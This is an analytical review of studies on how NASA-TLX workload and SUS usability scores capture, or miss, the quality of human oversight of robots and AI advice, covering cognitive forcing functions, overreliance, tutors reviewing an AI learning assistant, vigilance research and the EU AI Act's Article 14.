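*Learning From a Steady Hand* (2026) reports workload by experience, but only for eight people, three of them engineers who had used the system before and five of them novices. They used a glass pipette to move tiny beads under a microscope.

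| Method | Engineers' TLX | Novices' TLX | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the pipette by hand | 60.3 | 80.2 | 19.9 |
| Guiding a robot arm that holds it | 34.0 | 43.0 | 9.0 |
| Clicking on a target and letting the robot align it | 7.4 | 10.1 | 2.7 |

From the first method to the last, workload fell by 70 points among novices and 53 among engineers. This difference may be a floor effect rather than a skill-by-interface interaction, since the engineers' workload started at 60.3 and couldn't have fallen by 70.

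The opposite pattern appeared in an earlier experiment with people from the robotics industry. For *Augmented Reality for Industrial Robot Programmers*, Stadler, Kain and colleagues recruited 19 men, including programmers, software engineers, maintenance workers and managers. Thirteen rated themselves as advanced or expert in programming industrial robots, and the researchers counted the other six as novices. For simplicity, everyone steered a Sphero, a small robot ball, with a tablet through three exercises based on real programming tasks, such as teaching a robot a path.

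In one session, the instructions were on a paper plan about two metres away, which people had to remember or walk back to. In the other, the tablet showed the points and paths over its live view of the workspace. This use of augmented reality meant people didn't have to remember the plan, but it was not delegation because it didn't take over any of the steering.

| Measure | Experts, paper | Experts, AR | Novices, paper | Novices, AR |
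|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 50.00 | 39.23 | 42.08 | 40.14 |
| Mental demand | 64.6 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Completion time | – | Slightly longer | – | Much longer |

The experts' overall workload fell significantly (p = 0.02), but the novices' did not. Stadler and colleagues attribute this to the expertise reversal effect, in which help that suits beginners can hinder experts. They propose that the simple shapes suited experts, who needed no further explanation, but gave novices too little information. This is possible, and novices did suggest more improvements in the interviews.

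But the published averages don't support that explanation for mental demand, which fell by 20 points in both groups. The novices' figures in the table are calculated from the averages for all 19 men and for the experts. The novices' change wasn't significant (p = 0.19) because there were only six of them. The other five subscales together fell by about 45 points among experts but rose by about 8 among novices. Slower work may have made the novices feel more hurried or less successful, but the paper doesn't break those subscales down by skill.

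The experts' overall workload score fell by 8.8 points more than the novices', but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −4 to +21. The evidence is too weak to conclude that augmented reality helped experts more.

Neither group's increase in time was significant, and the longer times don't necessarily mean worse work. The prototype sometimes lagged, there was no time limit, and people took more care with augmented reality because it showed them when they were off the path. Some said seeing their errors made them more stressed. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so they can't tell whether the extra time produced better paths.

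### What three subscales leave out

Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) used only half of NASA-TLX in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*. Seven people monitored a simulated drone that was collecting information about disaster casualties, once with standard displays and once with added guidance from an AI that interpreted the state of the mission and suggested what to do. Each task took about five minutes.

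| Subscale, 1 to 5 | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 |

Scores fell by an average of about one step per person on each subscale. Saha and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and they don't report varying the order of the conditions, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

The researchers left out physical and temporal demand, reasoning that people sat still and that these demands were the same in both conditions. That is reasonable for physical demand, but people can feel more or less time pressure even when the mission's pace stays the same. AI prompts could make people feel less rushed by highlighting what matters, or more rushed by adding text to read. The researchers themselves describe triage as requiring quick decisions under time pressure.

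Saha and colleagues give no reason for omitting the performance subscale, which is probably the more serious loss. Hart and Staveland kept it partly because people's view of their own success affects how hard they try next. Without it, the three remaining ratings would look just as good even if the AI had made people less successful and they knew it. Saha and colleagues didn't measure how well people did the task either. They asked about trust only in the AI condition, where it averaged 4.64 out of 5, but people can trust an assistant that gives wrong advice.

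Leaving out subscales also changes the size of the result. The three ratings fell by an average of 0.95 points, or 24 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the missing three hadn't changed, the full score would have fallen by only 12 points. If each of them had risen by one step, the full score would have stayed almost the same. In the galaxy study, where all six subscales are available, keeping only these three would have increased the fall from 14.3 points to 19.3.

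A shorter questionnaire can still be good if researchers test it first. Hart and Staveland considered using only three factors (time pressure, stress and mental effort) but concluded that these couldn't represent a broad range of tasks. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced frustration and performance with emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's performance. Their factor analysis favoured the new version, and they suggested considering whether to remove physical demand too, which would leave a five-item measure of mental workload.

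### The effort of commanding and the effort of judging

Anyone who delegates work to a system has to tell it what to do and then judge whether it is doing the right thing. NASA-TLX combines both kinds of effort in one set of ratings. In the herding game, judging was fairly easy because people could immediately see when a mistake sent the flock the wrong way. They still had to watch the flock's shape and decide when to change the command, but they didn't have to wonder whether the helper had misunderstood them.

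The Moon-rock experiment gives some idea of how the two can separate. With the joystick, people spent 32% of their viewing time on the gripper and 20% on the platform where the rocks had to go. When the robot did the moving, the figures were 8% and 39%. He and colleagues interpret this as a shift from tracking the arm to supervising the result. Average time per rock also fell from 48 seconds to 18, so commanding the arm had clearly become easier.

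But unlike with the joystick, people who delegated couldn't correct the arm just before it released a rock, even if they correctly judged that the rock was about to land in the wrong place. When the target area was small, they placed 93.8% of the rocks successfully with the joystick and 87.5% by delegation. The average error rose from 2.4 cm with the joystick to 4.1 cm by delegation.

The workload scores don't show this problem because people rated each control method only once, after all 12 rounds, so a single rating covered both easy and precise placements. They even rated their performance as better with delegation overall. When He and colleagues asked which method people preferred for each kind of placement, a slight majority chose the joystick for precise work.

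Rating commanding and checking separately would help here, as it would with coding agents. Researchers could also make the robot err in some rounds and record whether people notice and how quickly they step in. Lower workload ratings would then count in the interface's favour only if people still caught the errors. But 90-second rounds can't show how well people would keep watching over a whole shift.

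## Decision aids that make people think before accepting AI advice

In the herding game, people could see at once when the robot scattered the flock. People who take advice from an AI often get no such signal and may accept a wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make people think before they accept the advice. These measures, called cognitive forcing functions, come from medicine, where doctors use checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules about excluding alternatives. Much of the later research on AI advice built on this experiment, which shows why a pleasant interface can be bad at helping people catch mistakes.

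### Deciding, waiting or asking first

The researchers analysed data from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. The AI was simulated, and on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

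| Design | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestions at once, with estimates of carbohydrates saved and similarity of flavour |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestions only after clicking a button |
| Update | The suggestions only after making a decision, which people could then change |
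| Wait | The suggestions after a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image |

"Explanation" and "uncertainty" are the simple designs, and the last three are the forcing designs. Each person used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, including three on which the AI was wrong. This table combines the forcing designs because they didn't differ significantly from one another.

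| Measure | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the task difficult, 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex, 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it frequently, 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
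| Trusted the AI's suggestions, 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Overreliance fell by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), but people with a forcing design still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. For the complete answer, which also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which wasn't significant.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that people with forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right:

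Simple designs: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

Forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Compared with the simple designs, the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If the AI were wrong half the time, the same figures would give 47% accuracy with the forcing designs and 40% with the simple ones. Forcing people to think is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

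### What a designer would choose from the ratings

The average ratings only partly support the claim in Buçinca and colleagues' abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in preference and trust were small and not significant, and difficulty ratings were almost identical. The correlations are stronger evidence for the claim. When the AI was wrong, people who found the right ingredient more often tended to trust and like the system less and find the task harder.

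The researchers used single statements instead of NASA-TLX or SUS. However, their statement about frequent use is nearly the same as the first one in SUS, and the one about complexity resembles the second. If the other eight SUS answers had been equal, the simple designs would have led by:

2.5 × (0.16 + 0.31) = 1.2 points

A designer who always picks the interface with the lowest TLX and the highest SUS would choose a simple design here, because workload was tied and the simple design had a small lead in SUS. But people using that design followed the wrong advice 64% of the time instead of 48%. The designer would not see this problem in the scores, because neither questionnaire has an item about noticing the AI's mistakes.

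A gap of 1.2 points is so small that another study could easily find the reverse. The greater danger is that a team that repeatedly keeps the better-rated version will tend to remove checks one by one, because people prefer to avoid mental effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies based on NASA's method and found this preference across many kinds of task.

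### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In this table, "high" and "low" refer to the two halves of the sample.

| Measure | High, simple | High, forcing | Low, simple | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right one when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
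| Found the task difficult, 1 to 5 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| Would like to use it frequently, 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions, 1 to 5 | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

The high group benefited most clearly, since only its overreliance fell significantly, but its trust in the system and preference for it also fell significantly. The researchers worry that forcing designs could widen the gap between the groups, because the high group was already more accurate overall. They may be right, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of whether their improvements differed.

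People who enjoy thinking (the high group) followed wrong advice more often, partly because the low group made more mistakes of their own. With the simple designs, the low group chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group. A low rate of overreliance can therefore come from random errors as well as careful checking, so researchers also need to report how often people got the answer right.

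### Forced thinking without a higher workload score

Thinking more doesn't always raise workload ratings. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before their final verdict, one group answered a question about what the AI had assumed, another answered a question about what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and a third answered both. The fourth group just clicked "Proceed".

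Workload, measured with NASA-TLX without the physical demand subscale, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39). Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no question. People who answered both questions rated them the most helpful, although they weren't significantly better at spotting errors than any other group. A designer who relied on helpfulness ratings would have chosen the longest version without any clear benefit.

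In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions lowers the odds of accurate feedback by more than half. This appears to contradict the first analysis. Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards, because in the second analysis people do better on the tasks with errors, while in the simple averages they do worse. If so, the corrected result would favour the question about assumptions, even over asking no question. Dropout may also be a problem. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, yet only 45 people finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the group with no question, so the less patient participants may have left.

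*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a gentler method that also reduced overreliance. People saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest. The researchers tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, whereas several kinds of explanation had none.

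Higher effort doesn't always make people dislike a design either. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to adjust an imaginary portfolio of funds. With one assistant, they wrote down their reasoning and the AI commented on it, while with the other they pressed a button to get recommendations.

| Measure | Comments on own reasoning | Recommendations |
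|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |
| Confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 67% | 43% |

The writing assistant took twice as long and had a higher workload score than the other assistant, but was almost as popular. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that some people want to stay involved in realistic decisions, unlike the crowd workers who did simple tasks in earlier studies. They report only descriptive statistics, but if each person's two TLX scores correlated at 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 points lower to 11 points higher with the writing assistant.

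When people wrote first, their portfolios were slightly more diversified across countries but slightly less diversified across industries. The researchers interpret the drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied as a possible sign of overreliance. This is plausible, but the study included no deliberately wrong recommendations, so it can't show which assistant helped people catch errors.

### Effort spent on the answer and on the interface

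Users can spend effort usefully on judging or developing the AI's answer, or waste it on struggling with the interface. Chen and Gero (2026) made a similar distinction in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, when they added six kinds of obstacle to a chatbot. Twenty-four people wrote short texts with each version, with an ordinary chatbot, and without a chatbot.

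One version, Elenchus, replied only with questions about the user's ideas. Another, Hold Reveal, blurred the answer unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, which took both hands. A third, Timer Lockout, hid the answer again after 15 seconds. TLX scores, calculated without temporal demand, were significantly higher for all six versions than for the ordinary chatbot. All six also increased the mental demand and effort ratings, but interviews showed that the effort went into different things. One participant found that the questions from Elenchus gave directions for thinking, but was busy coping with the "sudden loss of info" when using Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal.

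NASA-TLX's effort rating combines the effort of using the interface with the effort of evaluating the AI's answer. Suppose a redesign removes a clumsy pop-up, which lowers a reviewer's effort rating by 15 points, and adds a question about the AI's evidence, which raises it by 15. Her TLX score stays the same, although she now spends that effort evaluating the answer. If the designer had only removed the pop-up, her raw TLX score, which averages six ratings, would have fallen by 2.5 points (15 ÷ 6). Removing a useful check that took the same effort would have lowered it by the same amount.

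Separate ratings would help here, as they would with robots and coding agents, but people may not be able to tell the two kinds of effort apart reliably, so researchers also need to know what people did and whether they caught errors. In Chen and Gero's study, five of the six versions, including Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout, significantly improved people's memory of what they had written, perhaps because copying the AI's text was so inconvenient that some people wrote their own. The study didn't test whether people also became better at noticing errors in the text.

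### Trained tutors, novices and wrong advice

Domain skill seems to protect somewhat against wrong advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online without that training. After a short lesson, everyone judged whether tutors' praise for students was effective, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The published overreliance figures are 66% for tutors and 74% for non-tutors (p = 0.005), but those averages include a condition without AI. This table shows that condition separately.

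| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question without AI | 52% | 54% |
| Average of the four AI interfaces | 70% | 80% |
| Increase | 18 points | 26 points |

Non-tutors were still more accurate overall with the AI, at about 76% compared with 72% without it, because the advice they followed was usually right. Tutors more often overrode correct suggestions. However, without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors, and they were 17 years younger on average. Their resistance to the AI may have come from confidence or age rather than better judgement.

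Written explanations made people slower and more likely to accept wrong advice. Average time per question rose from 6 or 7 seconds when people saw only the AI's verdict to between 10 and 12 seconds when they saw its reasoning, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Longer response times therefore don't prove that people checked the answer.

Medical studies also find that experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The evidence on whether experts follow AI less often is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making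 in Medicine* counted four studies in which they did and seven that found no clear relationship. A low workload score on an oversight interface is therefore even weaker evidence of careful checking when the user is a novice.

### When checking becomes too much work

Critics of forcing designs have a good case too, because overloaded people also check advice badly. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using an AI's input because weighing it up was so burdensome. It also cites research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians who get too many recommendations accept far fewer of them.

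In their own experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, each time choosing first and then seeing the AI's advice, as in Buçinca's "update" design. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got good advice on the last two.

| Accepted the advice at the end | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
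| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

This is a skill-by-interface interaction (p = 0.016), although "skill" here means people's opinion of their own financial ability. The decrease among the others wasn't significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement. Another possible reason is that the experts grew tired of pointless corrections rather than of advice in general. One group got no advice, while the other got a recommendation that sometimes meant switching from a good option to an equally good one.

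People also work around checks they dislike. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words, so one participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the AI's earlier answers. On average, people took longer with each of the six versions than when writing alone. Outside a study, many would presumably go back to the ordinary chatbot or write the text themselves. A low SUS score may be an early sign that people will avoid a check in daily use.

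A moderate amount of friction is probably best. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a study by Inan and colleagues of pauses and clarifying questions in AI conversations. People skimmed when there was too little friction and were unnecessarily burdened when there was too much. The right amount also varies from person to person. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of six designers, one designer compared the obstacles to a game, while others resisted them.

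Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only for the few decisions where they are likely to improve the result. That would spare people most of the extra work, but it requires a system that can predict when its advice is likely to mislead them. A designer without such a system can still first reject any interface with which people accept too many errors deliberately placed in the AI's advice, then use TLX and SUS to choose among the rest.

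## Tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant for three months

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study worked with the AI for a single session, but many people oversee AI as a regular part of their job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant for a three-month lecture period. After the researchers changed the oversight interface, the tutors' SUS answers tended to improve, but they still didn't know whether their work affected the AI.

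### The interface and the six changes

The assistant, ALA, was a chatbot that helped 159 students with weekly statistics exercises. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised records of the students' conversations with ALA and wrote comments on what it should have done differently. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. The comments didn't feed directly into ALA, because the lecturer first wanted to check their quality and how they might change its behaviour.

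Like the developers who reviewed an agent's finished code, the tutors checked the interactions afterwards. Nobody could have followed all 2,493 live. If each interaction was a separate conversation, the required reviews covered at most 8 × 5 × 12 = 480, about a fifth.

The tutors were advanced students who knew the statistics well, and half had tutored before. They were less sure of their understanding of AI, which they rated 3.5 out of 5 on average. Faas and colleagues don't compare the experienced tutors with the new ones, and with four people in each group, a comparison could have shown little.

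One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the tutors discussed the oversight work in one-hour workshops in weeks 6 and 12. In the first workshop, they called the reviewing repetitive, and most of them didn't know whether their comments had any effect. The researchers introduced six changes in week 9, and the tutors rated the interface on SUS before and after them. The tutors also filled in questionnaires four times, mainly about how they experienced their work.

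| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Liked being able to pick the more interesting ones |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Hardly discussed it, though one saved cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Valued it, but wanted comments sooner and more often |
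| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to see | Enjoyed the "sense of community" |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who couldn't reply | Used it to correct specific problems |
| AI behaviour change | Revised ALA's instructions once, using themes from the tutors' comments | Found the work more meaningful, but wanted continual updates |

The revised instructions told ALA to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints. This was the only time during the study that the tutors' comments changed ALA.

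### Why eight people are too few for a test

SUS answers tended to be more favourable after the changes, but the tutors disagreed about whether the interface was inconsistent or cumbersome, and they varied in how confident they felt using it. Some may have taken "this system" to mean the page on which they wrote comments, and others ALA itself, and the two could differ a lot in consistency.

Faas and colleagues ran no significance tests because eight people are too few. A test would be possible on paper, but it would detect only a very large or very uniform improvement. Suppose seven of the eight tutors had given the new interface a higher score and one a lower score. If the changes had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 7% of the time:

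2 × (8 + 1) ÷ 2⁸ = 0.07

Only a unanimous result would be significant on this test (p = 0.008). A test that also uses the size of each change would do somewhat better, but not by much. If the individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, half the figure in the CAD study, the true improvement would have to be roughly this large for an 80% chance of detecting it:

2.8 × 15 ÷ √8 ≈ 15 points

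Even that is slightly optimistic, because the formula assumes a larger sample.

More tutors would have made the estimate more precise but wouldn't have shown what caused the improvement, because everyone received all six changes at once and no comparison group kept the old interface. By the final questionnaire, the tutors also had several more weeks of practice, which may raise SUS scores without any change to the software. The tutors met every week and could discuss the interface, so their ratings weren't fully independent.

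### The missing feedback

The tutors' main worry was that they couldn't see what their comments achieved. One said they "don't know whether it helps". All eight still raised the problem in the second workshop, even though they had seen ALA change once by then.

SUS couldn't have revealed this problem because none of its ten statements is about whether a person's work has any effect. Even if the submit button had deleted each comment, a tutor who didn't know this could still have found the page simple, consistent and quick to learn. The statement about confidence comes closest, but a tutor can be confident about using the page without knowing whether anyone acts on the comments.

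The work questionnaire was more relevant but still incomplete. It measured mastery by asking whether tutors had clear goals and received feedback on their performance. Mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors between the workshops and stayed the same for the eighth. The feedback inbox could explain part of that rise, because it showed tutors how well they were reviewing, though not whether ALA had improved.

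By contrast, seven of the eight ratings of how well the oversight work connected tutors with other people stayed the same or fell, even though tutors praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature made tutors more aware of the contact they were missing, especially with students. If so, the tutors judged a better interface by a higher standard. The same problem arises when people rate workload before and after gaining experience.

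The researchers argue that a better interface can't solve the whole problem. Tutors also disagreed about what ALA should do, and one noticed that they had judged a behaviour to be a fault in one chat and its opposite to be a fault in another. An interface can display such disagreements, but someone has to decide which behaviour is right.

### SUS statements that fit oversight badly

SUS works best for systems people use to do their own work. An overseer uses an interface because someone has to check the AI, and five of the ten SUS statements fit that job poorly. This table shows invented answers from a novice and a trained overseer reviewing the same conversations.

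| SUS statement | Novice's answer, 1 to 5 | Trained overseer's answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4: reviewing seems easy | 2: careful reading is tiring |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1: sees nothing that needs explaining | 3: sometimes asks an engineer why the AI failed |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5: the buttons are obvious | 2: judging the answers takes training |
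| 9. Felt confident | 5: the AI's answers look right | 3: knows that some errors are hard to spot |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 1: started at once | 4: studied the AI's typical mistakes |

On these five statements, the novice earns 19 points and the trained overseer 7. If each earns 15 points on the other five, their scores are:

Novice: 2.5 × (19 + 15) = 85

Trained overseer: 2.5 × (7 + 15) = 55

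The person better prepared to catch the AI's mistakes scores the same interface 30 points lower. A designer trying to raise that score might remove the training or hide the AI's uncertainty.

Making people want to use a system often is a poor goal for some oversight interfaces. A panel for stopping a dangerous system should be easy to use, but people hope they will rarely need it. With ALA, wanting to review more conversations could have both benefits and drawbacks. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the conversations, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from the AI may come to depend on it for the judgements they need in order to check it.

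Needing help lowers the SUS score, but it is also ambiguous. An overseer who can't find the right menu has a usability problem, while one who asks an engineer about a strange failure may be doing the job well.

The SUS statements about learning assume that less learning is better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Faas and other co-authors, describes overseers as typically either domain experts who can judge the AI's output or specialists trained to detect its failures. For such overseers, it is irrelevant whether most people could learn the system quickly. Thorough training may also lower the system's SUS score, because overseers will truthfully report that they had a lot to learn.

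An overseer's confidence is useful only if her judgement is sound. A novice who relies too heavily on the AI may never discover the mistakes that would have lowered her confidence.

Real answers could easily be the opposite, as they were among McLellan's geoscience users. A novice might feel lost, while an overseer with a year's practice might no longer remember the training. Without knowing what each person had in mind, a researcher can't tell whether a gap between novices and trained overseers comes from the interface or from the demands of the job.

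### One workload rating for a long period

Faas and colleagues didn't use NASA-TLX. Their three questions about whether the work was tolerable covered constant pressure, conflicting expectations and interference with home life. They also asked whether the task required a lot of thinking, but counted a high rating as a sign of stimulating work. In NASA-TLX, the same rating would increase the mental demand score and therefore the overall workload score.

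The tutors mostly found the workload manageable, but their tolerability ratings fell somewhat over the term. One complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors' own courses also became busier towards the end of term, so they may have had less time for the reviewing even if it was no more difficult.

A single rating at the end of such a period could refer to several kinds of workload. *A methodology for modeling and predicting mental workload* distinguishes the load at a given moment from average, peak, accumulated and overall workload. Average workload is the typical load over the period, peak workload is the highest, and accumulated workload is the total. The next table applies these ideas to three invented oversight shifts, treating ratings as if the steps between them were equal.

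| Shift | Average | Peak | Accumulated (rating × minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour at 40 | 40 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 50 minutes at 30, then 10 at 90 | 40 | 90 | 2,400 |
| Two hours at 40 | 40 | 40 | 4,800 |

All three shifts have the same average, but they need different remedies. The ten difficult minutes might require a second person or a clearer alarm, while the two-hour shift might just need a break. If an overseer rates each shift at 40, the designer can't tell them apart.

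People who rate their workload after a task may not report the average. Ballard and Stewart (2025), in *Comparing Post-Run and Retrospective Minute-by-Minute Workload Scores*, ask whether a NASA-TLX score given after a long flight simulation reflects the peak or an aggregate. In *The peak-end effects in controllers' mental workload evaluation*, 20 professional air traffic controllers rated simulated tasks whose most demanding moments and endings varied. The peak significantly affected the ratings, and the ending had a marginally significant effect.

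*Peak-End Effects for Subjective Mental Workload Ratings* describes an experiment in which people did three tasks, one harder than the others. They gave significantly higher ratings of mental demand and effort when the hard task came last. The overall TLX score was also higher, but not significantly.

If an overseer's rating were halfway between her peak workload and her workload at the end, the second shift in the table would score 90, because it ends at its peak. If the hard ten minutes came first, the same work would score (90 + 30) ÷ 2 = 60. Real ratings are unlikely to follow such a simple rule, but a difficult case near the end could still make one interface look more demanding than another.

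Skill can also change when workload peaks. A trained overseer may spend ten demanding minutes on a suspicious answer that a novice approves without checking. Her peak is higher because she noticed the problem. The novice's shift looks easier throughout, and no method of averaging the ratings would reveal the missed error.

### Watching for rare events

The overseer of a reliable AI has little to do most of the time, but the vigilance research Hart mentions suggests that the overseer's workload score could still be high.

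In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003), 64 students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, they saw an image of a part for a fifth of a second. Each image showed a large dot between two small ones, and the part was faulty if one small dot was 1.5 cm from the large dot instead of 1 cm. Only 50 of the 1,000 parts were faulty.

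Half the students pressed a key when they saw a faulty part. The others pressed it for every good part and held back for a faulty one, a routine that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly. Both groups caught fewer faulty parts as the session went on, and they gave similar workload ratings, near the upper end of NASA-TLX. Students who sorted playing cards gave ratings near the lower end.

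Grier and colleagues tested two explanations for why people miss more as time passes: the repetitive task leads them to withdraw their attention, or constant attention is hard work that uses up their mental resources. The high ratings favour the second, since people who had stopped trying would presumably report less effort. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a review of the field by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, reaches a similar view.

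Card sorting lasted four minutes and the inspection lasted 50, so some of the gap in workload could have come from the length of the session. Only 16 students in each inspection group filled in NASA-TLX, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

Other vigilance tasks get less extreme ratings. In a 40-minute task in *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004), overall scores were in the middle of the scale, but frustration rose steadily. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* cites Grier's review of published scores, in which the average was 52.24 for 174 monitoring tasks and 41.52 for driving a car.

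Underload is demand so low that attention and performance suffer. It can occur alongside these high ratings because staying alert can take a lot of effort even when there is little to do. The score then depends on whether the person keeps making that effort, so an overseer's score could fall just when she stops watching and her oversight fails.

The tutors' task differed from monitoring a live system because they chose when to read and always had a conversation in front of them. Faas and colleagues observe that reviewing records afterwards replaces long uneventful periods with repetition. Tutors described the work as boring and tiring, and one eventually didn't want to read any more. They could stop and return later, which people monitoring a live system often can't do.

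People may also not realise that their attention has slipped. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described continuing to prompt an AI and approve its actions without thinking about the content, and some didn't notice this at the time. A workload questionnaire can't record a lapse that the person is unaware of, and click logs may not reveal it either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, because missed errors are direct evidence that the overseer's judgement has deteriorated.

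### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in education, hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

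Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. Systems in use before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

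ALA helped students with exercises, which Faas and colleagues describe as a less critical use of AI. They note that the law may require oversight when AI helps to grade or assess students. A supplier selling a grading system to a university might be tempted to offer a high SUS score as evidence of good oversight. This table compares the abilities that Article 14 calls for in overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, with what SUS covers.

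| What overseers must be able to do | What SUS covers | More direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Nothing | Whether they detect planted faults |
| Stay aware that they may rely on it too much | Only confidence in using it | How often they accept wrong output |
| Interpret its output correctly | Nothing | Whether they can explain sample outputs |
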